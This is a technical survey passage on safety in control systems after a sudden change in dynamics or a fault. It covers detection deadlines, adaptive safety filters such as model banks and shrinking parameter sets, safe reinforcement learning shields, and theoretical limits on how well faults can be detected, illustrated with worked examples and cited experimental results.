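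The car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes, and its combined error fell each time. But the trigger reacts to the car's predicted position and motion and doesn't test whether the model is right. If rain had also weakened the recovery controller beyond the error its proof allows, the tube would no longer have marked the last safe moment.

### Deciding before a critical event

In systems that change through separate events, a forbidden event takes the place of the unsafe set. *Safe diagnosability* requires that, after every fault and before the forbidden event, the detector has observations that no fault-free run could have produced. Detecting every fault within a fixed number of steps isn't enough, because the forbidden event could happen first.

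When the 10-unit spacecraft battery from earlier powers both sensors, it loses 2 units per step if healthy and 4 if leaking. After one step, either battery has sent only the 80% signal. After two steps, a leaking battery has fallen to 2 units and sent its 50% signal, while a healthy one still holds 6 units. A detector with a clock can therefore identify the leak at step 2, one step before the battery runs out. If switching to the other battery takes one step, the detector leaves just enough time. If switching takes two, the detection is correct but too late, and the designer needs an earlier signal or a larger battery.

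### The computation's own run time

The machine keeps moving while the deadline is being calculated. If the calculation takes c seconds and the reaction takes r seconds, an alarm based on a deadline of t seconds has to come within t − c − r seconds of the state from which the calculation started. For the model car with a 0.2-second deadline, a 0.1-second calculation would use up half the time before the detector had tested anything. Akowuah and colleagues mention a data-based method that took 39 minutes to estimate a reachable set. Such a method can help prepare a table of deadlines in advance, but it is too slow to calculate them while the car is moving.

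For Xu and colleagues' platoon, finding the recoverable time window and adjusting the threshold took less than 5 milliseconds of each 40-millisecond step on a desktop computer. Working out which sensors to trust took another 24.4 milliseconds. This slower calculation runs in parallel, and its result describes a slightly earlier state, so the fast update has to carry it forward to the present. A slower computer would widen the range of possible states and so force a lower threshold, even with the same detector.

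Late measurements use up the same time. When Chahine and colleagues delayed every measurement by 0.05 seconds, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 578. A delay of 0.1 seconds raised it to 969. With measurements on time, reducing the tyres' friction by a quarter raised it only from 309 to 402.

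## Can adaptive and learned controllers stay safe without waiting for an alarm?

A controller can carry several models at once and choose only commands that are safe under all the models that still fit recent data. It then doesn't have to wait for a test to reject its model or switch to a fallback. As measurements rule models out, the controller can choose from more commands. Ruling them out still takes time, because only data from the changed machine can show which models now apply.

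### A bank of candidate models

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, build a safety filter of this kind. It holds a *bank*, a finite list of dynamics models with, for example, different winds and payloads. After each step, every model predicts the latest state from the previous state and command. The filter squares each model's prediction error and adds up the squares over a window of the last W steps. Model j stays in the *retained set* if its sum E_j satisfies

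E_j ≤ E_min + η

where E_min is the lowest sum in the bank and η is a tolerance. The filter then finds the command closest to the normal controller's choice that satisfies the barrier condition for every retained model. With η = 0, it uses only the best-fitting model, unless several are tied. With a large enough η, it retains the whole bank.

This filter only compares the models with one another, unlike guaranteed model invalidation. It therefore needs no bound on the noise, but it can drop a correct model.

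### Flights in reversing wind

In the simulation, a quadrotor descends through five gates, each 0.84 metres wide. The sideways wind reverses without warning three times, and an unknown payload makes the quadrotor 30% heavier. The bank holds 11,341 models, none of which matches the true conditions exactly. The window is 5 steps long, or 0.1 seconds. Every filter starts from the same 26 random positions.

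| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF, with η = 0, 0.01 or 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust, fixed worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed worst-case filter stayed safe only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back.

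Part of LBA-CBF's lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The three adaptive filters estimate an additional force on the drone, but not the payload's effect on how strongly the rotors accelerate it, which LBA-CBF's bank includes. Also, every collision under the adaptive filters happened after the drone came near an obstacle and no available command satisfied the barrier condition. The software then passed on the normal controller's command, which steers straight for the goal. A better emergency command might have prevented some of these collisions.

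Retaining more models kept the drone further from the obstacles. In tests that also included randomly altered courses, the median closest distance was 16.7 centimetres with η = 0, 21.0 with η = 0.01 and 26.7 with η = 0.05. The filter also changed the normal commands less overall at the higher tolerances.

AL-Sunni and colleagues then tested the filter on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, with 250,000 models and a 3-step window. When a fan pushed the hovering drone towards an obstacle, it crashed after about 8 seconds with a fixed-model filter but hovered safely for more than twice as long with LBA-CBF. On flights past the obstacle, LBA-CBF kept the drone out of the unsafe set in all eight runs, while the fixed-model filter failed in six of eight, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). LBA-CBF also kept the drone safe with a payload swinging beneath it, and the team then cut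 the payload loose in flight. The fixed-model filter had already failed with the payload attached, so the team could not compare how the two filters handled the release.

On F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale race car, the bank supplied the model for a predictive controller. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, whereas with a fixed model it crashed on both. The tyres stayed the same throughout each run, so these tests show that the method can correct a wrong model, but not how it handles a sudden loss of grip. All the hardware tests used η = 0, so they don't test the protection from retaining several models.

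### The delay returns as a choice of tolerance

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system safe, but the proof depends on three demanding conditions. At every step, the retained set must contain a *conservative* model, one whose predictions never make a command look safer than it is. Some available command must satisfy the barrier condition for all retained models. If commands affect the position only through the acceleration, the change in dynamics must not by itself break the limits that the barrier function places on the motion.

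The retained set is most likely to lack a conservative model just after an abrupt change, because the window still contains data from the old dynamics for up to W steps. Suppose a bank has only two models, wind from the left and wind from the right. Their predictions always differ by the same amount, whose square is q, and the measurements are exact. The wind has long come from the left and then reverses. After j steps in the new wind, the left-wind model has a summed error of j q and the right-wind model one of (W − j) q. The filter retains the right-wind model as soon as

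j ≥ (W − η/q) / 2

| Tolerance η, with W = 5 | Steps until the filter allows for the new wind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| q | 2 |
| 3q | 1 |
| 5q | 0 |

A tolerance of 5q removes the delay, but it also keeps both models when the wind never changes, so the designer can either accept some delay or always guard against both winds. If the bank contains many wind strengths, the best fit is close to the average wind over the window, so with η = 0 it takes about five steps to reach the new value.

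AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that if the bank contains a conservative model, a tolerance equal to that model's summed error minus the lowest sum in the bank is sufficient. The controller can't calculate this value while running because it can't identify which models are conservative under the new dynamics, so the team chose the tolerance, η, by experiment. The only value certain to be enough is the difference between the highest and lowest sums, but this keeps every model in the bank, so new data no longer make the filter less cautious. In the simulation, full protection would have meant preparing for every wind the bank covered, including winds up to 4.7 times as strong as the real one.

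The version with η = 0 probably succeeded in the simulation because its delay was short. An unexpected acceleration of 5 metres per second squared moves the drone only 2.5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, much less than the 16.7 centimetres it typically kept from the obstacles. A designer can reserve this margin deliberately by setting the delay N in the tightened safe set to the longest time until the filter retains a conservative model.

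Retaining several models helps when the data are uninformative, as they are while a car rolls straight ahead. A filter with a suitable tolerance then keeps the slippery-road model and brakes early enough for ice that no test could have detected. But it also has to brake that early on a dry road. With η = 0, sensor noise determines which friction value the filter uses.

This protection depends on discarding old data. If the car has just braked hard on a dry road, the window contains data that rule out ice, and the filter allows for ice again only after those data have left the window.

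### Why a shrinking set is unsafe after a change

Many robust adaptive controllers never discard such data. They start with a set of possible parameter values and remove every value that contradicts a measurement. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proves that this set can only shrink, and its safety proof relies on that. If the true values never change and start inside the set, no valid measurement can remove them, so the controller can reduce its safety margin without losing its guarantee.

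After a change, the set may no longer contain the true value. Suppose a car's friction coefficient could at first be anything from 0.3 to 1.0, and hard braking on a dry road narrows this to between 0.87 and 0.97. The road then becomes slippery, and the true value drops to 0.4. The controller still assumes at least 0.87, so at 20 metres per second it calculates a stopping distance of at most 23 metres, but the car needs 51. The next hard braking gives a range of 0.35 to 0.45. This doesn't overlap the old range, so the set becomes empty and the controller detects the change, but perhaps too late.

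A smaller change can go unnoticed. If the true value drops to 0.84 and a measurement allows anything from 0.79 to 0.89, the controller keeps the overlap, from 0.87 to 0.89, which excludes the true value but isn't empty.

Limiting the calculation to recent measurements doesn't necessarily help. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) uses a moving window, but at every step it intersects the new set of parameter values with the previous one, so values ruled out by old measurements stay excluded after those measurements leave the window.

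To follow a changing parameter, the controller has to enlarge the set of possible values before applying each new measurement. If the parameter can change by at most r per step, enlarging the set by r in every direction keeps the true value inside. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this for an unknown offset in a linear system whose maximum rate of change is known. In the robust version of the controller, the limits on the state hold for every offset still in the set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an alarm.

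For the car, suppose friction could change by at most 0.01 per step of 0.1 seconds. A set with a lower end of 0.87 would then take 47 steps, or 4.7 seconds, to include 0.4 again, and the real friction couldn't fall any faster. But a car can drive onto ice within a single step. To allow for that, the bound r would need to be about 0.5, and the controller would have to prepare for ice at every step, however much dry road it had measured.

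*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) argues that it is reasonable to limit how fast the dynamics can change, because adaptive control only works in practice if they change more slowly than the system responds to commands. This limit fits gradual wear better than sudden failure. The paper also assumes a fixed outer set that always contains the parameters, which serves as the wider bound in a margin calculation.

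Enlarging the set of possible parameter values can also leave the system in a state that the controller no longer considers safe. In *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, the region the system may use depends on the largest possible parameter error. The region grows as the set shrinks, so the system stays inside it, but the region contracts if the set suddenly expands. If a car was allowed to be 24 metres from an obstacle because friction was thought to be at least 0.87, the controller can't guarantee that it will stop in time once the set includes 0.4 again.

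The controller therefore has to plan for the expansion in advance. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) does this for a spacecraft that frees a stuck structure on another spacecraft. Its controller finds the set of parameter values consistent with recent measurements, enlarges that set to allow for change, and predicts how it could grow over the whole planning period.

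In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) apply a similar precaution to a backup controller. They estimate the unknown parameters, bound the error in each estimate, and tighten the safety conditions according to how much those errors could change the predicted backup path. The guarantee depends on these bounds, and a bound that holds only for constant parameters would fail after the parameters change, just as a shrinking set does.

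### Forgetting after a suspected change

A controller can also forget selectively, discounting old data only when a change seems likely. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned dynamics model. A neural network, trained in advance and frozen, turns the state and command into a list of features. A weighted sum of these features corrects the predictions of a standard model, and the robot updates only these weights as it moves.

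In ordinary Bayesian updating, a long record makes the estimate slow to change. In the simplest case, if n equally informative old measurements support one value and m new ones support another, the estimate has moved only m / (n + m) of the way. ARCADE multiplies the influence of the old data by β² at a suspected change, where β is between 0 and 1. The fraction becomes

m / (β² n + m)

With 100 old measurements and 10 new ones, ordinary updating moves the estimate 9% of the way. With β = 0.3, it moves 53%.

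To decide when to do this, ARCADE asks how much more likely the latest residual is if the dynamics have just changed. With Λ as this ratio and π as the probability of a change before the measurement, the updated probability is

π Λ / (π Λ + 1 − π)

If changes are expected once in 100 steps, a residual that is 100 times more likely after a change raises the probability that one has occurred to only about 50%. ARCADE can make predictions without first having to settle whether a change has occurred. It keeps several possible histories of changes, each with its own weights, and averages their predictions according to how well each history fits the data.

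In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, with pushes and reductions in mass, ARCADE's cumulative prediction error was 5.8, compared with 10.3 without change detection and 24.0 without any updating. On a real quadrotor that dropped its payload in flight, the benefit of forgetting was smaller. In the hardest setting, with a 175-gram payload at 2.5 metres per second, the typical tracking error was 26.9 centimetres with a fixed model, 13.5 with ordinary updating and 12.0 with ARCADE, so ordinary updating accounted for most of the improvement.

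Yadav and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the total extra squared prediction error compared with the best sequence of models chosen in hindsight. For T steps, κ changes and ℓ features, regret grows at most in proportion to log T + κ ℓ log T. This shows that the model learns efficiently, but it doesn't limit each error separately. A regret of 50 square metres would still allow one prediction to be off by about 7 metres just after a change, when the robot may be close to a wall.

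The controller also uses the model's uncertainty only to give tracking errors more weight, not to keep a larger distance from obstacles. A designer who wants that margin would have to add it separately.

### Collisions that faster detection didn't prevent

Experiments with learned monitors suggest that a faster alarm may not help much if the machine is already too close to danger. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* by Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), two simulated robot arms share a work area of 0.6 by 0.4 metres. One arm switches behavior at a random moment, for example from helping the other to blocking it. The other arm's predictions of its partner's behavior then become wrong, although its model of its own motion stays correct.

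The team counted a collision whenever the arms' tips came within 10 centimetres of each other. After the change, runs without detection averaged 2.34 collisions, and detection reduced that average to between 0.99 and 1.29, depending on the method.

A controller that was alerted to every change after one step still had 1.07 collisions per run. The practical detectors took about 10 to 12.5 steps on average to detect a change and did about as well. Slow detection therefore can't explain most of the remaining collisions. The arms may already have been too close when the behavior changed, or the new strategy may have brought them together. A better detector wouldn't help in either case, but extra distance between the arms before the change could help in the first.

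Naik and colleagues' results offer limited support for their conclusion that reliable detection is the main bottleneck. The methods detected between 30% and 86% of changes within three steps, yet their collision counts differed little. They also report that every method detected all changes within five steps, which can't be true of the same runs that produced average delays of 10 steps or more.

Detection didn't reduce collisions in a second set of longer runs. There were 2.4 collisions per run without detection, 2.6 with immediate detection of every change, and between 2.6 and 3.5 with the practical detectors. Naik and colleagues suggest that switching strategy abruptly can itself move the arm into danger. One method detected 97% of the changes but left the arms within 15 centimetres of each other for 13.4 steps per run, compared with 5.0 without detection.

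### A certificate that comes after recovery

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies actuators that weaken while the current task isn't using them, so ordinary measurements contain no sign of the fault, as with the valve that opens only halfway. The method sends test commands to find the weak actuator, estimates its remaining strength and strengthens the commands to compensate. It does all this before issuing a certificate for each task the robot may have to do next.

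The certificate is a lower bound on the task's expected total reward. If the predicted reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and α is the accepted chance of error, the bound is

μ − σ √((1 − α) / α)

For α = 0.1, the bound is three standard deviations below the mean. The robot uses the repaired controller only if the bound reaches a required minimum. Otherwise, it uses a fallback.

In one comparison of eight methods, this method detected the most faults, 75.6%, and its average delay was 12% shorter than the next best. Its detection rate ranged from 16.5% on a simulated humanoid to 99.5% on a simulated swimming robot. The certificate was wrong in 15.4% of cases in that comparison.

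Even a correct certificate covers only the reward from a later task, so it doesn't rule out an accident before or during the test commands. A designer would need a separate safety margin for that period, and could provide it, for instance, by keeping recovery plans feasible during the diagnosis.

### Violations, averages and regret

Safe reinforcement learning has the same gap between the change and the response, and its guarantees cover that gap to different degrees. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the usual constraints, including those that limit the probability of a violation or plan for the worst case, are assumed to remain valid after deployment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) reports tests in which fixed constraints reduced violations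 but remained vulnerable under strong changes, while constraints that adapted to current and predicted conditions reduced violations further. However, these results do not guarantee a limit on violations before detection.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate properties such as friction and mass from recent motion. Their shield predicts the result of several possible actions, subtracts an allowance for prediction error and removes actions that look unsafe. They prove that the long-run average rate of violations is at most

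δ + ε (1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its allowance, and ε accounts for steps when the shield has no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. The limit applies to an average over unlimited time, so 500 violations in a row after a change would not affect that average if the system were safe afterward. The tests also kept the hidden properties constant within each run, so they don't show what happens when friction changes partway through.

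One part of the shield does protect the robot before a change is detected. If the robot is so far from danger that no action could make it unsafe in one step, the shield allows the chosen action without using the learned model. This check remains valid for the next step even after the dynamics change, as long as the robot still can't move farther in one step than assumed. It doesn't guarantee that a safe action will exist after that step.

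*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a method that tries to act before the surroundings change. It forecasts how much they will change and tightens the safety limit on actions if the forecast is larger than the changes from which the learner has recovered in the past. In simulated highway merging, the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic fell from 6.9% to 4.4%.

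That figure is weak evidence about what happens just after a change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, or about 500 changes in each period of 1,000 steps. Without the method, the rate was almost the same much later, at 7.0%. Tomashevskiy states that the theory gives no unconditional safety guarantee, and a sudden failure that nobody can forecast wouldn't trigger the tighter limit.

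A bound on the total number of violations is stronger than a bound on their average. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) bounds the number of mistakes a controller can make with any unknown system from a given class. This suits a process that can survive a few bad steps, but it isn't enough protection if a single mistake means a crash.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that prevents violations at every step, even before new information arrives. It treats control as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves and the controller sees the state up to δ steps late. The shield allows an action only if the system can stay safe from every state it might have reached since the last observation. The method calculates the safe strategy for a delay of one step, discards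 the states from which it fails, and repeats the calculation for longer delays. A state's *controllability value* is the largest delay at which the controller can still keep the system safe from that state, which resembles a detection deadline.

In a driving simulator with 0.5-second steps, the shields made a car brake earlier as the delay grew, and the car avoided collisions in every scenario tested. The calculation for a junction with two cars took 13 seconds for a one-step delay and 167 seconds for a three-step delay. In tests with pedestrians, rounding in the game model sometimes left the shield with no action it considered safe, although no violation followed.

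| Work | What it limits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | violations at every step | correct game model, known longest delay |
| Bujarbaruah and colleagues, robust version | violations at every step | known bounds on noise and rate of change |
| AL-Sunni and colleagues | violations at every step | conservative model always retained, safe command available |
| *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* | total number of mistakes | system belongs to the assumed class |
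| Kwon and colleagues | long-run average rate of violations | correct allowance for prediction errors |
| Yadav and colleagues | total extra prediction error | limited number of changes |
| Nguyen and Huynh | reward after recovery | correct model of faults and uncertainty |

The delayed-observation shield assumes that the rules of the game are known, but a designer could adapt it to a change in dynamics. The designer would model the road's friction as one of the environment's moves, which the controller detects up to δ steps later. This requires a list of possible friction values and a guaranteed limit on the detection delay. The shield would have to allow for ice that began at any time in the last δ steps.

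For the car 22 metres from an obstacle, such a shield would set the same speed limits as reserving margin for the delay. If information about the ice could take three steps of 0.5 seconds to arrive, the shield would allow up to 8.5 metres per second.

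## What if danger arrives before any test can respond?

A controller that waits for late information needs a command that is safe under every model it can't yet rule out, and sometimes there is no such command. Suppose a cart rolls towards the edge of a table at 1 metre per second, and somebody may have wired its motor backwards. The motor can change the cart's speed by 2 metres per second every second, so the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop. When it is exactly that far from the edge, it has to brake at once. But the command that brakes the cart under one wiring speeds it up under the other, and waiting fails under both, so no controller can save the cart in both cases.

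At 0.5 metres from the edge, the controller has room to test the wiring by braking as if it were correct and reversing the command if the cart speeds up. But it has to detect the mistake within 0.11 seconds, and by then the cart's positions under the two wirings differ by only 2.5 centimetres. If the position sensor can be off by 2 centimetres, its readings may be the same in both cases.

In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) defines a *commitment* as the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under a model that may still be true. The measurement after a commitment comes too late to justify it, so the evidence must come before the action. At 0.25 metres, every command the cart's controller could send is a commitment.

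### A limit on every test

With random noise, two models rarely produce exactly the same readings, but a similar argument applies. The *total variation distance* δ between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if their data never overlap. An alarm within n steps is an event that depends only on the data from those steps. If δ is the distance between the data distributions with and without the mismatch, then

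P(alarm within n steps, mismatch) − P(alarm within n steps, no mismatch) ≤ δ

The first probability is 1 minus the probability of a miss, and the second is the probability of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

P(miss) + P(false alarm) ≥ 1 − δ

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, apply the same reasoning to a safety filter. Suppose an action is safe under one hypothesis and unsafe under another. Let β be the probability that the filter blocks the action when it is safe, and α the probability that it allows the action when it is unsafe. Allowing the action is also an event, so its probability can differ by at most δ between the two hypotheses, which gives

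α + β + δ ≥ 1

Their hypotheses concern the system's hidden state, but a designer can treat the unknown model as part of that state.

Safe operation is still possible under the inequality. If a road may be either dry or icy, braking early is safe in both cases, though the car arrives later. A filter can also set α to 0 by never allowing the doubtful action. For a machine that can safely stop, the limit therefore reduces performance. The cart can't safely do nothing, so the limit means an accident under one of the two wirings.

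### Eight steps to detect a failure

The failed-actuator machine from earlier can tolerate a delay of at most 11 steps, even if it starts exactly at its set point. If the fallback needs 3 of them, 8 remain for detection. Suppose the failure shifts every residual by 0.5 and the readings have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, as with the boat's current. For a shift s and a standard deviation σ, the distance after n readings is

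δ = 2Φ(√n × s / (2σ)) − 1

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For 8 readings, this is 2Φ(1.41) − 1 = 0.84. The probabilities of a miss and a false alarm therefore add up to at least 0.16 for every possible test.

One test reaches this limit. It adds up the eight readings and sounds the alarm if the sum is above 2, which gives a 7.9% chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a failure. Repeated every eight steps, it would cause a false alarm about once in 100 steps. If the operator accepts only a 1% chance of a false alarm over the eight steps, even the best test misses 31% of failures, and at 0.1% it misses 60%.

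These figures assume that the test is given the time when the failure would begin. A real detector doesn't have this information, so it does worse. In Tajer and Heydari's two-reading comparison, which used a shift of the same relative size, the best detector met the deadline in 45.5% of cases at the worst onset when false alarms came about 20 steps apart. A test given the onset time could reach about 55% with a similar false-alarm rate.

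The machine's actual situation is also worse, because ordinary disturbances can raise its deviation to as much as 1.0 before the failure. From there it can tolerate only 9 steps, which leaves 6 for detection, and the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.22.

Wan and colleagues give a general upper limit on δ for Gaussian readings, but it can be too loose to reveal the problem. In the eight-step example, the limit is 1.41. Since δ can never exceed 1, this rules nothing out, and the designer needs the exact distance.

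### Why the time runs out

A better detector helps with some of the causes, but not with a sudden jump. If a fault throws the machine from its set point to a deviation of 7, a single reading is enough to show that something is wrong. But the machine can then exceed its limit of 10 after two more steps, and the fallback needs three.

If the state changes smoothly, very little information may be enough to prevent violations. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves that a controller that doesn't know the system's dynamics can't guarantee zero violations from a single sample, but can with slightly more information under certain assumptions. Its algorithm uses the stored previous state and command to calculate how the state is changing. This wouldn't help a machine that jumps into the unsafe set between two samples.

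Fast instability leaves less time to detect a failure and react to it. The table shows how quickly the number of steps falls from eight as the failed machine's deviation grows faster, if the residual still shifts by only 0.5.

| Growth per step | Longest tolerable delay | Left after a 3-step reaction | Smallest sum of the two error probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 steps | 8 steps | 0.16 |
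| 20% | 8 steps | 5 steps | 0.26 |
| 50% | 5 steps | 2 steps | 0.48 |
| 100% | 4 steps | 1 step | 0.62 |
| 200% | 3 steps | none | 1 |

In practice, faster growth often makes the residual larger as well, which would make detection easier than these figures suggest.

Slow actuators also leave less time for detection. In the earlier water-tank example, the level rises by 4.5 units while the valve closes, so an alarm raised when the level is above 95.5 units is too late for a tank that holds 100, even if the detector is perfect.

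Weak signals are a problem for the detector itself. In *Restorative Control and the Limits of Safe Model Discrimination*, Myers (2026) studies interventions that must produce a lasting recovery and then end, such as a leukaemia drug that the patient can eventually stop taking. In Myers's simplified model, the controller splits a treatment between a harmless route and one that causes irreversible damage, but it doesn't know which is which. If it did, it could send the whole treatment through the harmless route.

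In the numerical example, damage must stay below 0.05 units under each model, while recovery takes a total exposure of at least 0.504 units. If the controller uses one fixed plan for both models, any exposure it sends through a route counts as damage under one of them. A plan that is safe under both models can therefore deliver less than 0.1 units of exposure in total, which is too little for recovery under either.

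Measurements hardly help, because the two models' outputs differ by less than 0.0001 before the damage reaches its limit. With 100 readings and a noise level of 0.01, the chance of failing to restore the patient safely under one model and the chance of causing failure under the other add up to at least 0.955. Reducing the noise tenfold lowers this minimum only to 0.549. If the designer requires a 90% chance of safe recovery under one model, the chance of failure under the other is at least 87% with the noisier sensor and at least 48% with the better one.

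Taking more readings, even with gentler commands, doesn't help if each informative action uses up margin and nothing restores it. Saligrama gives the example of a machine in which a command u uses θu² of a fixed thermal margin and shifts a sensor reading by θu, where θ is zero if the machine is healthy and positive if it is worn. Suppose θ is 1 for the worn machine, the margin is 8 and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 1. Eight commands of size 1 would use up the worn machine's margin, and δ would be 0.84, as before. Thirty-two commands of size 0.5 would also use up the margin, but each would provide only a quarter as much information, so δ would again be 0.84.

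Alarms may even come after the harm. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) simulate attacks on a three-tank plant. They report that the alarm came 16.5 seconds after the safety violation in one attack (17.5 by the paper's timestamps) and 30.3 seconds after it in another. A third attack raised no alarm.

When a sensor is missing, δ can be exactly zero. Wan and colleagues show that if no available command reveals the difference between two hypotheses, then α + β is at least 1 after any number of readings, however the controller chooses its commands.

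A sensor that can check only one place at a time causes a milder version of this problem. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of several components drifts towards its limit, and the controller can inspect one component per step. Suppose there are 20 components and time for eight inspections. Even with perfect readings, 12 components remain unchecked. If none of the eight is faulty, the controller can still stay safe by protecting all 12. Each extra component it has to protect lowers the machine's output, and in Saligrama's model protecting 12 cuts output to a twelfth.

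The remaining cause is a mismatch with no known limit on its size. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study software that checks a fixed sequence of commands before a robot carries it out. The software uses a few measured transitions to predict a tube that should contain the robot's path. They prove a *trilemma* for plans that enter a region without data. The software can't, all at once, guarantee that the tube contains the path of every system that fits the data, keep the tube's width finite, and assume no limit on the model error away from the data.

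The proof starts with a system that fits the data and changes its dynamics only in a small region that the plan crosses and no measurement covers. One version shifts the next state by a in some direction, and the other shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both fit all the data, but their next states are 2a apart, so the tube's half-width must be at least a. Without a limit on the model error, a can be arbitrarily large. Limiting the error's size and requiring it to be smooth allows a finite tube, but the tube's width still can't fall below a minimum that depends on the plan.

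The trilemma concerns plans checked in advance, but a detector that runs during operation also fails under the same construction. If *a* can be large enough, the first step under the changed dynamics ends in the unsafe set, before there is any residual to test. For the same reason, the p-fault-tolerant sets of Ballotta and colleagues are empty for arbitrarily severe faults.

### What each remedy costs

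The table roughly compares some remedies for the failed-actuator machine. Each row changes one property of the eight-step example and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Steps for detection | Smallest sum of the two error probabilities | Smallest chance of a miss with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Fallback takes 1 step instead of 3 | 10 | 0.11 | 20% |
| Deviation grows by 5% instead of 10% | 11 | 0.10 | 16% |
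| Limit of 20 instead of 10 | 13 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Sensor error of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.04% |

The better sensor helps most because halving the error has the same effect as taking four times as many readings, and none of the other changes even doubles the number of readings. But a better sensor doesn't help when a jump leaves too little time to react, and Myers's example shows that even a tenfold improvement may not be enough when the signal is very weak.

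Measuring a different quantity can work better than measuring the same one more precisely. Saligrama notes that continuous, direct measurement of the remaining margin can remove the limit in the examples where actions use up margin. Myers shows that with exact, continuous measurement, a very small trial dose would reveal the harmful route. But with any Gaussian noise, a finite number of readings can't bring the risk to zero under both models while still allowing recovery. Better sensing also requires extra hardware, which can itself fail.

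Lower speed gives the detector more time. At 20 metres per second, the car 80 metres from an obstacle had 1.15 seconds to detect ice. At 15 metres per second it would have 3.1 seconds, because it approaches more slowly and needs less room to stop. However, the car would also be slower on dry roads, which account for most trips. Restricting a machine to a smaller operating region has a similar drawback, and it can't help if even the centre of the region is too close to danger, as it was for the failed-actuator machine with a 12-step delay.

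A machine can sometimes recover the lost speed by learning. In Saligrama's braking example, a vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from the same distance D without knowing its maximum braking deceleration θ. It starts each approach at √(2Dθ), using the lowest value of θ that is still plausible, and then brakes fully. This is safe and measures θ, so the vehicle can start the next approach a little faster. Over many approaches, the average difference between its speed and that of a vehicle that knows θ shrinks towards zero. But the proof holds only if θ never changes, so ice that formed between two approaches would make the learned speed unsafe.

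A controller that is robust from the start needs no diagnosis. In Myers's example, splitting the treatment in proportion to the two tolerances would restore the patient under both models, provided the tolerances add up to more than 0.512 units, about five times the tolerance in the example. Wan and colleagues' filter can allow only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and switch to the fallback when no such action exists. The machine then has to be cautious even when nothing is wrong. This approach fails for the cart 0.25 metres from the edge because the two wirings have no safe command in common.

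Passive physical protection, such as a raised rim around the table, would save the cart. The rim works whichever way the motor is wired, and it needs no alarm or model. In a process plant, a relief valve opens under the pressure itself, and an overflow pipe drains a tank that is too full. Such protection adds weight and cost, and it may spill product or damage the machine when it acts. It can also stick or clog without anyone noticing. The designer still has to limit the size of the mismatch, because an overflow pipe that is too narrow for the inflow won't keep the tank from overfilling.

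A faster fallback is the natural fix for slow actuators and for some jumps. If a fault throws the machine to a deviation of 7 and the alarm sounds immediately, a fallback that takes effect within two steps could still keep the machine within its limit. A faster fallback helps less when signals are weak, as the table shows. It may also require stronger actuators, which can do more damage if they fail.

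The last option is to accept a weaker, probabilistic claim. Missing 31% of failures may be tolerable if the actuator almost never fails and the resulting accident is minor. The designer then has to limit the probability that the whole set of allowed actions contains an unsafe one, not just the probability of wrongly accepting each unsafe action. Wan and colleagues consider a filter that wrongly accepts each unsafe action with a probability of 5%. If a planner proposes ten unsafe actions and the filter's errors are independent, the filter accepts at least one with a probability of 40%. With fifty proposals, the probability is 92%.

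### Fast mismatches and slow ones

A machine built to withstand every mismatch is slow or expensive, but detection can't protect it from the fastest ones. A designer can therefore build the machine to withstand fast mismatches without an alarm and use a detector for the slow ones, reserving enough margin to cover the time detection takes.

For the machine with the failed actuator, suppose a detector always raises an alarm within five steps and the fallback needs three more. If the deviation starts at no more than 1.0 and grows by at most 15% per step, the machine stays within its limit for those eight steps, so the designer can leave such failures to the detector. Faster growth requires something that acts without an alarm, such as a spring that pulls the machine back towards its set point. The spring has to be strong enough for the fast failures, but the normal controller doesn't have to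 prepare for them at every step.

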